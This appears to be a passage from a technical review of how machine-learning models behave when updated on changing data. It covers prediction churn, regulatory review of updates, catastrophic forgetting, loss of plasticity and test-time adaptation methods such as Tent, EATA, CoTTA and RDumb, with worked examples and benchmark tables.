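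The agency is still developing its approach. On 18 August 2026 it asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI and monitor them after release (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published its own guidance on change plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

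China's regulator is stricter and, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, does not allow devices to learn while in use. A model retrained on new data needs a new review if its performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version. This comparison limits bio-creep because the reference stays the same between registrations. But a small test can miss a real loss. With 1,000 test examples and 5% churn, a one-point loss would fail to reach significance about 70% of the time, and the update would count as minor.

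### When the world has changed

The experiments on reducing churn used data that did not drift. Adam and colleagues call this the standard assumption in the field, because it ensures that any churn comes from the update itself. Jiang and colleagues' formula shows what happens when the relation between inputs and answers changes. It can also be written as

h = g + λ · (p − g)

so an update moves the model a fraction λ of the way from its old probabilities to the new truth. λ is therefore a step size, like the fraction a in the filter that tracks a single number. Suppose the share of spam among emails of a certain kind jumps from 10% to 80%. With λ at 0.5, the updated model gives them a 45% probability of being spam and keeps delivering them, however many new examples it trains on. The next update, which starts from 45%, reaches 62.5% and finally blocks them. Distillation makes predictions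 steadier in the same way as a smaller step does, and pays for it with lag.

The 2016 method would react faster in this example because it ignores the old score wherever the new label contradicts it, which is the case for 80% of these emails. With both settings at 0.5, the average target is +0.22, so the new model blocks the emails after one update. Ignoring contradicted scores probably made the method do worse than distillation on stable data, but it may help under real drift. The comparisons between the two methods did not test this.

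A fixed limit on churn causes a similar problem. If a change in the world makes 12% of the old answers wrong, and the operator allows only 5% of predictions to change, at least 7% of all answers stay wrong until later updates. The limit should therefore rise as the old model's measured accuracy on recent data falls.

Keeping both versions has a less visible drawback. The old model remains just as confident about inputs whose correct answer has changed. The new model, if it trains on old and new examples together, is trained on contradictory labels for these inputs and is probably less confident. The system would then serve the outdated answer for them. The proof that the combination loses no accuracy doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the old model's confidence still matches how often it is right.

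The result of validating a snapshot depends on the age of the test data. Suppose a candidate is 5 points better than the serving model on today's data but 10 points worse on data from before the change. If a third of the test examples are from before the change, the measured difference is zero, and an operator who requires a gain rejects a useful update. Testing only on recent examples avoids this, but having fewer examples makes the measurement noisier, which is the same tradeoff as with any sliding window.

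Updates are harder to validate when drift is slow, because each one gains little. After a sudden change the gain is large, and at 20% churn about 120 labelled examples are enough to confirm a gain of 10 points. Confirming a one-point gain at the same churn takes 12 days at 1,000 labelled examples a day, and the data may have drifted further by then. Labelling only the changed predictions reduces the work, but it doesn't shorten the wait if the true answers arrive late, as they do for fraud.

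The hardest case is drift that changes which model is better. Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that were worse than the approved version on average but better at certain times. The policy with both safeguards ended with 63% sensitivity, compared with 77% for never updating, because it approved proposals while they were temporarily better. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021), the journal version of the study, therefore recommends tracking the scores of all earlier proposals and checking that their order stays stable before relying on such a policy. If the order keeps changing, a retired version may become the best again, but the tested policies never return to an earlier version.

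## Deep networks on changing data, 2017 to 2026: forgetting, sudden dips and loss of plasticity

Snapshot validation compares one finished version of a model with another. A deep network that keeps training passes through thousands of versions in between, and its knowledge, its answers and its ability to learn can all change. Researchers usually study these changes by training a network on a sequence of tasks with sudden switches between them. These abrupt changes are simpler than real drift, but researchers know exactly when the data changed. They also supply correct answers or rewards throughout, which a model that adapts without labels does not receive.

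### Protecting the weights that matter

McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network forgot its old sums because the new ones changed weights that both relied on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, which appeared in a journal in 2017, proposed to slow down only the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), trains the network on a new task B by minimising

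loss = (loss on B) + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of the old task. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, which measures how steeply the old task's loss curves upwards as the weight moves. Each term acts like a spring that ties a weight to its old value, and the springs on important weights are stiffer. λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. (It works in the opposite direction to the λ in distillation, where a larger value allows a larger move.)

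Suppose two weights must each move by 1 to suit the new task perfectly, and both have an importance of 1 for that task. For the old task, one has an importance of 10 and the other 0.1. Minimising the sum of the two losses moves each weight a fraction 1/(1 + λF) of the way, where F is the weight's importance for the old task and λ scales the old task's loss.

| λ | Move of the important weight | Move of the unimportant weight | Damage to the old task | Loss left on the new task |
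|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 5.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 99% | 1.30 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 9% | 91% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.91 |

With λ at 1, the network avoids almost all the damage to the old task, limiting it to 0.08, and cuts the new task's loss from 1.00 to 0.42. Larger values barely reduce the damage further, and they also restrict changes to the unimportant weight. An equal penalty on both weights that limited the damage to 0.08 would leave the new task's loss at 0.76.

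Kirkpatrick and colleagues made a series of tasks from handwritten digits by shuffling the pixels of every image, in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network quickly forgot the first task once it began learning the second. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved much of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the network learned the second task and retained the first, and its error grew only modestly as more tasks followed. The researchers also trained an agent on ten Atari video games in turn, with a total score of 10 meaning at least human level on all of them. The score stayed below 1 with ordinary training, while with EWC the agent learned to play several games. The agent also had a separate short-term memory and a few parameters specific to each game, so its performance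 was not due to EWC alone.

EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately, so it can misjudge the effect of changing several weights together. Suppose the loss on the old data is half the square of the change in the sum of two weights. Raising both weights by 1 increases that loss by 2, but the penalty is only 1. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the loss unchanged, but the penalty is still 1.

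The penalties also add up. If a weight has an importance of 0.1 for each of ten earlier tasks and λ is 1, it moves only halfway to its new best value, compared with 91% of the way after a single task. The network becomes steadily harder to change, like an adaptive filter with a shrinking step size. If the world has changed and the old answers are wrong, the penalty preserves the errors. The method also has to record the old weights at a particular moment, and gradual drift has no clear point at which to do this.

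A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), with the same title as the original paper, confirmed that EWC causes much less forgetting than ordinary training on shuffled and rotated digits, though it learns new tasks slightly more slowly. On harder tests, rehearsing stored examples has generally worked better than penalties like EWC's, especially when the network must learn new classes or new kinds of input.

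### Replay and the stability gap

Experience replay, the modern form of rehearsal, draws each training batch partly from new data and partly from a small memory of past examples. It is simple and widely used, and it usually looks successful when researchers test the network at the end of each task.

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested a network after every update. They split 100 classes of photographs into 20 tasks of five classes each and trained the network on them in order, with replay. Whenever a new task began, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell sharply and then partly recovered. They call this temporary loss the stability gap.

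At the end of the sequence, accuracy averaged 32.9% over all 20 tasks. The lowest accuracy on each earlier task after the network had learned it averaged 0.5%, though the network later regained a good part of what it had lost. The largest drop within ten successive updates averaged 56.6 percentage points, so at least that share of the predictions on those test images changed, and many later changed back.

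Testing only at the end of a task hides the stability gap because the model has had time to recover by then. Testing more often reveals more of it. De Lange and colleagues measured an average lowest accuracy of 3.6% when they tested every 1,000 updates, but 0.5% when they tested more often. They had chosen the settings that gave replay the best accuracy at the end of training, so poor tuning does not explain the dips.

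The gap also appeared with EWC, distillation and other common methods. De Lange and colleagues explain it by dividing each update into a part that learns the new data and a part that protects the old. In EWC, the protective part comes from a penalty that pulls weights back toward their old values. When the data switch, the weights are still at those values, so the penalty exerts no pull. The first updates follow the new data alone, and resistance builds up only after the weights have moved. Replay has a similar delay because the network already fits its stored examples, which produce only small corrections until training on the new data has made the network's answers to them worse.

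In a test on digits rotated by a different angle for each task, the gap grew as the tasks became less alike. A sudden large drift is therefore when a continually updated model is most likely to fail on cases whose correct answers have not changed. De Lange and colleagues add that an attacker who controls part of the data stream could cause such a drift on purpose. The simplest protection is to serve a snapshot of the model while a copy trains, and to replace the snapshot only after the copy has recovered. Users then avoid the dip but get the old answers for somewhat longer.

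Even a well-timed test can miss a loss if it uses the wrong reference. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to the planning software of self-driving cars, trained one planner on successive groups of scenarios and measured its driving score in simulation. Backward transfer was practically zero (−0.007), but the score had fallen by 0.135 compared with the original planner. Backward transfer counts only changes after each group's training ends, and almost all the loss had occurred by then. The planner's updates also changed the outcome of 26 to 29% of the scenarios outside the group it was learning, but the net result on those scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 points. At least 20 points of the change therefore consisted of gains and losses that cancelled out.

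### Policy churn in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using rewards. A DQN agent estimates how much reward each possible action would bring in a given state, such as the current screen of a video game, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. This rule for choosing actions is its policy. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared the preferred actions of such agents before and after a single training update on Atari games. The preferred action changed in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for another with a very different design.

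The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, but the measured answer was about one. An agent that makes ten million updates therefore changes its preferred action about a million times in each state. In Pong, each update still changed the action in about 5% of states after the score had stopped improving, so most of those changes could not have been adaptation.

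Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations.

| Possible cause | Test | Effect on churn |
|---|---|---|
| Several actions do the same thing | Offered every possible action in all games, which adds duplicates | Little change |
| The best actions are nearly tied | Used a learning rule that widens the gaps between estimates | Clear fall, but some churn remained |
| The agent's own changes alter its data | Continued training on data from a fixed policy | Stayed high |
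| The training targets keep moving | Trained on the rewards that actually followed | Stayed high |
| A deep network shares weights between states | Replaced deep learning with a linear model | Fell sharply |

They conclude that churn occurs only when the learning process is noisy and any update to the network can affect every state. On this account, churn combines the noise that moves an adaptive filter with the interference that made the arithmetic network forget.

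Some of the churn is useful, because an agent whose policy keeps changing tries more actions. DQN agents normally explore by taking occasional random actions, but on many games they learned well without them, as long as their policy kept churning. When a copy of the network, refreshed only every 7,500 updates or so, chose the actions instead, performance sometimes fell, and it often collapsed if random actions were also removed. A copy refreshed at least about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so exploration needs far fewer policy changes than training produces.

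A deployed classifier does not explore, so its users get no such benefit from these changes. The changes also seem much smaller outside reinforcement learning. When Schaul and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, the predicted label for the average image changed about ten times during training. They call this result preliminary, and the data did not drift.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

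The remedies so far assume that a network will learn new things well if it is free to change. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), which led to a 2024 paper in *Nature*, showed that this assumption can be false. The researchers turned ImageNet into a sequence of thousands of tasks, and in each one the network had to tell two kinds of object apart. The network kept its weights between tasks and was tested on new images from the current task, so forgetting could not affect the result. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. They used labelled images because reinforcement learning has other complications that could have caused the decline.

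Networks lose plasticity partly because some of their units stop working. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero on every example receives no corrections, so it keeps outputting zero. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that only a tiny fraction of units were still active in agents that had trained for a long time on changing games. Replacing the units with a kind that passes on both positive and negative inputs reduced the loss of plasticity, but the agents still forgot. Forgetting and loss of plasticity are therefore separate failures that can occur in the same network.

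Dohare and colleagues' remedy for loss of plasticity is continual backpropagation, which trains as usual but also continually resets a small fraction of the least-used units to new random weights. In their tests, the networks remained able to learn throughout. Because the reset units contribute little, each reset should change few predictions.

A related remedy, regenerative regularisation (Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, 2023), penalises each weight for moving away from its random starting value, whereas EWC penalises it for moving away from its value after the last task. One setting cannot serve every purpose, because EWC's penalty preserves old answers but makes the network less able to change, while regenerative regularisation keeps the network able to learn but pulls it away from what it has learned.

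The remedies do not work in every setting. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) tested many of them on agents that learn only from their latest experience. Several methods from other settings failed, and some did worse than no remedy, while regenerative methods helped consistently. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) trained simulated robots whose body mass changed smoothly. Continual backpropagation rarely beat ordinary training there, and it collapsed completely on the humanoid robot. Synaptic consolidation, the idea from neuroscience behind EWC, improved stability. Resetting units may help less when conditions change smoothly and later return to earlier states, because much of what the agent has learned remains useful.

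Loss of plasticity is also easy to overlook in a deployed model. A fall of 12 points over 2,000 tasks averages 0.006 points per task, far too little to detect by comparing successive snapshots. Kumar and colleagues note that the loss sometimes shows only after a long sequence of tasks. Periodically training a new network from scratch on the same recent data is a more sensitive check. If the new network does clearly better, the old one has lost plasticity or is held back by outdated knowledge, and replacing it may be worth the churn.

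### Can less churn preserve plasticity?

In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that reducing churn improved learning in some cases. Volatility and plasticity are therefore not two ends of one scale, because reducing churn would then always slow learning. They define churn as the change in a network's output on examples outside the training batch, which is a finer measure than the share of changed predictions.

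Their argument extends the overlap formula for linear models. When the network trains on example B, its output for example A changes by approximately

step size · (error on B) · (g_A · g_B)

where g_A lists how much A's output would change with each weight, and g_B does the same for B. The term in brackets is the overlap between the two examples. A table of the overlaps between all pairs of examples is called the neural tangent kernel. As a network trains on one task after another, its examples tend to overlap more and more, and the kernel loses rank, meaning that the network can make fewer independent changes to its outputs.

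Suppose the network's output is 1 too low for A and 1 too high for B, and it trains on both with a step size of 0.1. Suppose also that overlap is scaled so that each example has an overlap of 1 with itself.

| Overlap of A and B | Change in B's output when the network trains on A alone, relative to A's change | Updates needed to halve both errors when it trains on both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7 |
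| 0.5 | 50% | 14 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 69 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 693 |

When the overlap is high, the corrections for A and B almost cancel, so the network learns very slowly to treat the two differently. The same overlap causes churn, because training on either example alone moves the other's output nearly as far, so a network can be both volatile and slow to learn.

Tang and colleagues' method, C-CHAIN, draws a second batch of recent examples at each update and penalises changes in the network's outputs for them, which discourages overlap. They tested it on 16 video games, with five levels of each in sequence, and added up the average scores.

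| Method | Total score on the 16 games |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.0 |
| Full reset at every change of level | 70.8 |
| Springs towards the starting weights | 73.0 |
| TRAC, an optimiser designed for changing tasks | 77.3 |
| C-CHAIN | 101.8 |

C-CHAIN had the highest score on 14 of the 16 games. In the game where the researchers tracked the kernel, its rank stayed high under C-CHAIN but fell under ordinary training. Even the full reset did worse than C-CHAIN, partly because the agent's data keep changing within each level, so plasticity declines there too.

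Results on four simpler control problems are more mixed. C-CHAIN had the best total score but was clearly best on only one problem. On the other three combined, pulling the weights towards their starting values scored 125, against 25 for C-CHAIN. On the problem it won, C-CHAIN improved slowly at first. The researchers suggest that reducing churn may have slowed exploration, which fits Schaul and colleagues' finding that churn helps agents explore. All these scores measure performance on the current task, so they show that the agents could still learn, but not whether they remembered earlier levels.

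The result is weaker outside reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues also trained networks on two sequences of labelled digits, one with shuffled pixels and one with random labels. C-CHAIN beat ordinary training but did worse than a method that pulls the weights towards their starting values and one that limits their size. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning amplifying churn. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) describes how changes in an agent's estimates alter its actions, which alter its data and so its next estimates. A classifier's predictions do not usually affect its training labels, so it lacks this loop. Tang and colleagues also point out that the digit tasks are simple enough to have good solutions near the starting weights, which favours the other two methods.

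Other evidence suggests that churn is only part of the cause. The networks that Dohare and colleagues trained on labelled images lost plasticity without the feedback loop, though nobody measured churn in that experiment. *SingularClip* (2026) lists rival explanations, such as changes in the curvature of the loss. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) trained agents with methods that randomly alter copies of a network and keep the best ones, without gradients. The networks did not lose kernel rank under any of these methods. Under one of them, the weights grew so large that gradient training would have stopped working, yet the agents adapted after every change of task. A network state that stops one learning rule may therefore not stop another.

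The evidence that reducing churn preserves plasticity is therefore suggestive at best for a classifier that learns from drifting labelled data. The results also do not carry over to distillation, which reduces churn between deployed versions by keeping the whole new version close to the old one, and so causes lag after a real change. C-CHAIN instead limits the side effects of each small update and lets the network move as far as the new data require over many updates.

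### When the starting policy is worth keeping

How much an agent should preserve also depends on how well it performs when adaptation begins. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn first from a fixed dataset and then from their own experience. They wanted to explain why a method that works very well on one problem can fail on another.

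Their answer is to preserve either the pretrained policy or the dataset it learned from, depending on which has the higher average reward. Fine-tuning should stay close to the policy if the policy earns more than the average recorded in the dataset, and should keep replaying the dataset if the policy earns less. If the two are about equal, either choice should work.

They define stability as the largest drop below the better of these two starting points, and plasticity as the gap between the lowest and highest performance during fine-tuning. If the better starting point is 60 and the agent falls to 20 before climbing to 75, its stability is −40 and its plasticity is 55, and 60 − 40 + 55 gives the final 75. Plasticity includes recovery from the agent's own dip, so an agent that falls to 20 and returns to 60 scores 40 despite gaining nothing.

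The researchers tested the prediction in 63 combinations of task, dataset and pretraining method, using simulated robots and mazes.

| Starting point | Settings | Staying close to the policy worked better | No clear difference | Replaying the dataset worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy better than dataset | 32 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dataset better than policy | 23 | 1 | 3 | 19 |

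The prediction was right in 45 of the 63 settings and opposite to the result in three. It did poorly in the eight settings where the policy and the dataset were about equal, although the difference was small in six of them.

When the policy was better than the dataset, the most protective method was usually not the best. That method kept the cautious training rule from the first phase, which penalises actions missing from the data. It prevented early losses but limited later improvement, and it won mainly when the policy was already close to the best possible. Another method, which let the pretrained agent collect 5,000 steps of new experience before its first update, won in 27 of the 32 settings.

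When the dataset was better, resetting all network parameters and relearning with replay beat replay alone in 13 of 23 settings, even though the reset first destroyed the agent's performance. Without replay, the agent's estimates of future reward on the old data could become wildly wrong early in fine-tuning. The task stayed the same in these experiments and only the source of the data changed, so they do not test how an agent should balance old and new knowledge once the old data become outdated.

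## Adaptation without labels, 2020 to 2026: how errors build up, and when to reset

Those networks and agents received correct answers or rewards while they trained. Many deployed models get neither, or get them too late. For example, a car's camera may record thick fog that was rare in the model's training photographs, and nobody labels the new images. Test-time adaptation adjusts such a model using only the model itself and its unlabelled inputs.

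Adaptation without labels can work only for virtual drift, in which the inputs change but the correct answers stay the same. Fog changes how a pedestrian looks, but the correct answer is still "pedestrian", so a model may learn to recognize pedestrians again. If the correct answers change, the model cannot learn the new ones without labels.

### Tent: learning to be more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed that a model should adjust itself to become more confident. They had observed that confident predictions are more often right, and that models become less confident as images get more damaged. Confidence can therefore stand in for the missing labels. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of a prediction,

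H = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability that the model gives to class c. With two classes, a 50:50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, a 90:10 prediction 0.33 and a 99:1 prediction 0.06. Tent lowers the average entropy of each batch by gradient descent.

Tent changes less than 1% of a network's parameters. Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract each feature's average, divide by its spread, then multiply by a learned scale and add a learned shift. Tent recalculates the averages and spreads from every new batch and trains only the scales and shifts. When Wang and colleagues trained all the parameters instead, the result was never better than the unadapted model.

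Tent had an error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. Recalculating the averages and spreads without training anything gave 49.9%. The model started afresh for each kind of damage, so the test gave little evidence about long use. Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% on one hard shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers.

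### How one mistake leads to the next

A spam filter with a single adjustable number shows what can go wrong. The filter gives each email a score z and converts it to a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so positive scores mean spam. It adds the same shift to every email's score, and only this shift adapts. One step of gradient descent on the entropy changes the shift by

μ · z · p(1−p)

where μ is the step size. The change has the same sign as the score, so it always pushes the score further to the side it is already on. With a true label, the change would be μ · (y − p), where y is 1 for spam and 0 for genuine mail, and a wrong prediction would produce a push in the right direction.

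Suppose a genuine newsletter arrives several times, and the filter initially gives it an 82% probability of being spam. The step size is 1, which is large, so that the effect shows within a few steps.

| Copies of the newsletter so far | Shift | Newsletter's probability of spam | Another genuine email's probability of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 82% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 85% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 87% | 51% |
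| 3 | 0.66 | 90% | 56% |

After two copies, the filter also misclassifies the other email, which it had got right. Training on that email would have lowered the shift before, but now raises it, so the second mistake adds to the first. A true label on the first newsletter would have lowered the shift by 0.82.

Whether mistakes build up this way depends on how confident the predictions are. Suppose half of all emails are spam with a score of s and half are genuine with a score of −s, so that their pushes cancel, and then something raises the shift by 0.1. If s is 1 (73% confidence), the average push is +0.011, and the shift keeps growing until the filter classifies everything as spam. If s is 3 (95% confidence), the average push is −0.008, and the shift returns to zero. Very confident predictions hardly push at all, so the emails that have moved closer to the cut-off push harder and restore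 the balance. The same rule therefore amplifies small errors on hard data, where confidence is below about 82%, and corrects them on easier data.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, found a similar split in a slightly larger model with two input features, one carrying mainly the class and the other mainly noise. With moderate noise, Tent found good settings and stayed there. With stronger noise, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, because the model could become still more confident by relying on the noisy feature. An early gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a longer run is safe.

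Volatility caused by a model's own wrong labels differs from volatility caused by noise or interference. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, write each update as d + ε, where d is the step the model would take with true labels and ε is the error that wrong labels add. Noise in the data tends to average out, and interference stops when old examples return to training. But ε comes from the model's own state, so a larger error now produces worse labels and a larger ε later. Rerunning the same stream with true labels would separate this cause from the other two, since any loss that remains must come from noise or interference.

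### Collapse

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, ran Tent on ImageNet-C at the highest severity without resetting the model between corruption types. After three types, or about 2,300 updates, the model's accuracy had fallen towards 0% on both clean and corrupted images.

Collapse in the strict sense means that the model gives nearly all inputs the same few labels. Press and colleagues define it more broadly, as accuracy below that of the same model without adaptation. Their definition also includes milder failures, but applying it requires labels, which an operator in this setting lacks.

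Without labels, an operator can still see the mix of classes a model predicts. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tracked ten of the classes in a stream where all classes were equally common. The adapting model's predictions were varied at first, then narrowed abruptly until it no longer predicted any of the ten.

Other signals are less useful. Confidence usually stays high during a collapse, because the model is trained to raise it. The adapted weights grow without limit, but Press and colleagues found that this became visible only after accuracy had collapsed. Churn can also mislead, because a model that gives every input the same label has almost none.

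### Selecting examples and protecting weights

Niu and colleagues' method, EATA, tries to keep bad labels out of training. It skips every example whose entropy is above 0.4 · ln(number of classes) and gives more weight to the most confident of the rest. With two classes the limit is 0.28, so the model learns only from predictions that are at least 92% confident. The spam filter would have skipped the newsletter it gave an 82% probability of being spam, but it would still have learned from a newsletter it gave 95%.

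EATA also skips examples whose predicted probabilities resemble the running average of earlier predictions. This saves computation and should make the model less likely to predict an already dominant class even more often. On photographs with the strongest Gaussian noise, Tent's error was 71.6%. The entropy limit alone lowered it to 65.7%, and using both filters lowered it to 65.0% while training on only 19,121 of the 50,000 images.

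EATA then adds a penalty, like the one in elastic weight consolidation, that holds important weights near their original values. Since there are no labels, it measures importance with the model's own predictions on up to 2,000 undamaged images. In the run where Tent's accuracy fell to about 0%, EATA kept good accuracy on damaged photographs and nearly all its accuracy on undamaged ones.

### An averaged teacher

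Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, proposed a method called CoTTA, which keeps two copies of the network. The student trains on each batch, and the teacher supplies the labels. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's:

new teacher = α · old teacher + (1−α) · student

The usual α is 0.999, so the teacher works like the filter that tracks a single number, with a step size of 0.001. When the original model is unsure about an image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several randomly altered copies of it. After every update, CoTTA also resets a random 0.1% of the student's weights to their original values.

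Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but the student's errors tend to point the same way. The original weights' share of the teacher also shrinks, to αⁿ after n updates. With α = 0.999, that is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000.

The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes the averaged teacher as a source of stable labels. Sójka and colleagues found that this depends on the stream's length. They trained with CoTTA's loss but without its partial reset, and compared the averaged teacher with one whose weights never changed. The table gives the student's accuracy.

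| Source of labels | ImageNet-C once | ImageNet-C 20 times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Averaged teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Fixed teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% |

After one pass, the averaged and fixed teachers work almost equally well. After 20, the student with the averaged teacher does worse than a model that was never adapted. Averaging more slowly only postpones the problem. With α at 0.9999, CoTTA beat the version with a fixed teacher over 20 passes but fell far below it over 100.

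A fixed teacher breaks the feedback loop because the student's mistakes can no longer affect the labels. The teacher still recalculates its normalisation averages for every batch, so it adjusts a little to new conditions without carrying anything over between batches. It is less plastic, however, and Sójka and colleagues found that an adapting teacher can do better in the short run.

### Resetting everything on a schedule

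Press and colleagues suspected that the usual tests were too short to show which methods last. Each run of their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the common test, which goes through the 15 kinds of ImageNet-C damage once. A run takes about 117,000 updates at 64 images per batch. Each image has two kinds of damage, and from image to image one gradually fades as the other grows. The researchers set the strengths to keep difficulty constant within a run. An unadapted model classifies about 34% of images correctly on the easy runs, 17% on the medium ones and 2% on the hard ones.

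They also tested a deliberately simple method, RDumb, which uses EATA's two filters without the weight penalty and resets all adapted parameters to their original values every 1,000 updates. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Short test | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recalculated normalisation only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
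| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without the weight penalty | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

RDumb had the highest accuracy in every column. The method in the third row from the bottom differs from RDumb mainly in never resetting, so comparing the two shows what the resets add. The method without resets scored 43.8% on the short test, with no sign of trouble, but only 1.1% on the medium runs. CoTTA's accuracy was already declining on the short test, though it still ended above the unadapted model's, and it collapsed at all three levels of CCC.

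Recalculating the normalisation for each batch, with no training, beat every method in the study on CCC except EATA and RDumb. It keeps nothing from one batch to the next, so no error can build up.

A reset loses little accuracy here because the model adapts quickly. Without resets, accuracy on a new kind of damage peaked after about 200 updates and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy was also not very sensitive to the reset interval. On kinds of damage set aside for tuning, it was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. Restarts in the theory of drifting streams discard outdated data, whereas these resets also delete errors that the model's own updates have introduced.

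EATA's weight penalty prevents collapse in most of these tests, but it also slows adaptation and is less dependable than RDumb. On a vision transformer, a different type of image network, EATA scored 38.5% on the medium runs, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb. Strengthening the penalty lowered EATA's accuracy to 27.8% and then 16.5%.

### Resetting when predictions narrow

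A full reset also discards useful adaptation. Lim and colleagues compared RDumb's accuracy over the ten batches before each reset with its accuracy over the ten after. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, while the others raised it by 4.3. After a harmful reset, the model needed 214 batches on average to regain its earlier accuracy, over a fifth of the interval between resets. Each harmful reset exposes users to volatility caused by a fixed schedule rather than by any change in the data.

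Their own method, adaptive and selective reset, decides from the model's predictions when to reset and how much. For each batch, it averages the network's raw scores for every class over all the images, converts the averages to probabilities p̂, and calculates the concentration

C = Σ p̂(c) · ln p̂(c)

This is entropy with the sign reversed, so it rises as the predictions narrow. With 1,000 classes, it is −6.91 if the probability is spread evenly over all of them, −2.30 if it is spread evenly over ten, and 0 if one class has all of it. Averaging the scores first gives more influence to confident predictions, which drive most of the updates. Averaging the probabilities instead reduced accuracy on the hard runs to 0.69%.

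The method compares each batch's concentration with a running average:

new average = m · old average + (1−m) · C

Here m = 0.85 + 0.15φ, where φ is the share of the batch on which the adapting model and the original model disagree. m is 0.88 if they disagree on 20% of images and 0.985 if they disagree on 90%. The average therefore moves more slowly when conditions are far from those of the original training, because the predictions are then a poorer guide to what is normal.

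A batch triggers a reset when its concentration exceeds the running average. The average then returns to its starting value of −6.21, which corresponds to an even spread over 500 classes. This value is high enough that ordinary batches don't immediately trigger another reset.

The share of layers to reset is

r = 0.5 + 20 · (C − average)

with a maximum of 1. An excess of 0.01 resets 70% of the layers, and an excess of 0.025 or more resets all of them. The method starts at the output end and works backwards, because damage from wrong labels begins there. At least half the layers always return to their original values, while the ones nearest the input may keep what they have learned.

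A penalty then restores some of the lost knowledge. Between resets, the method records each adapted parameter's average value and importance. It uses a plain average because the latest values before a reset are the most likely to be corrupt. At each reset, it merges this record into a longer-running one, giving the newest stretch a weight of 10%. The penalty pulls important parameters towards the recorded values, most strongly when the adapting and original models disagree most. EATA's penalty instead pulls towards the original model.

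### What the adaptive reset gains

Lim and colleagues added both kinds of reset to existing methods, including ROID, which continually mixes some of the original weights back into the adapting model.

| Method | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EATA without the weight penalty | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| with a full reset every 1,000 updates | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| with adaptive and selective reset | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
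| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
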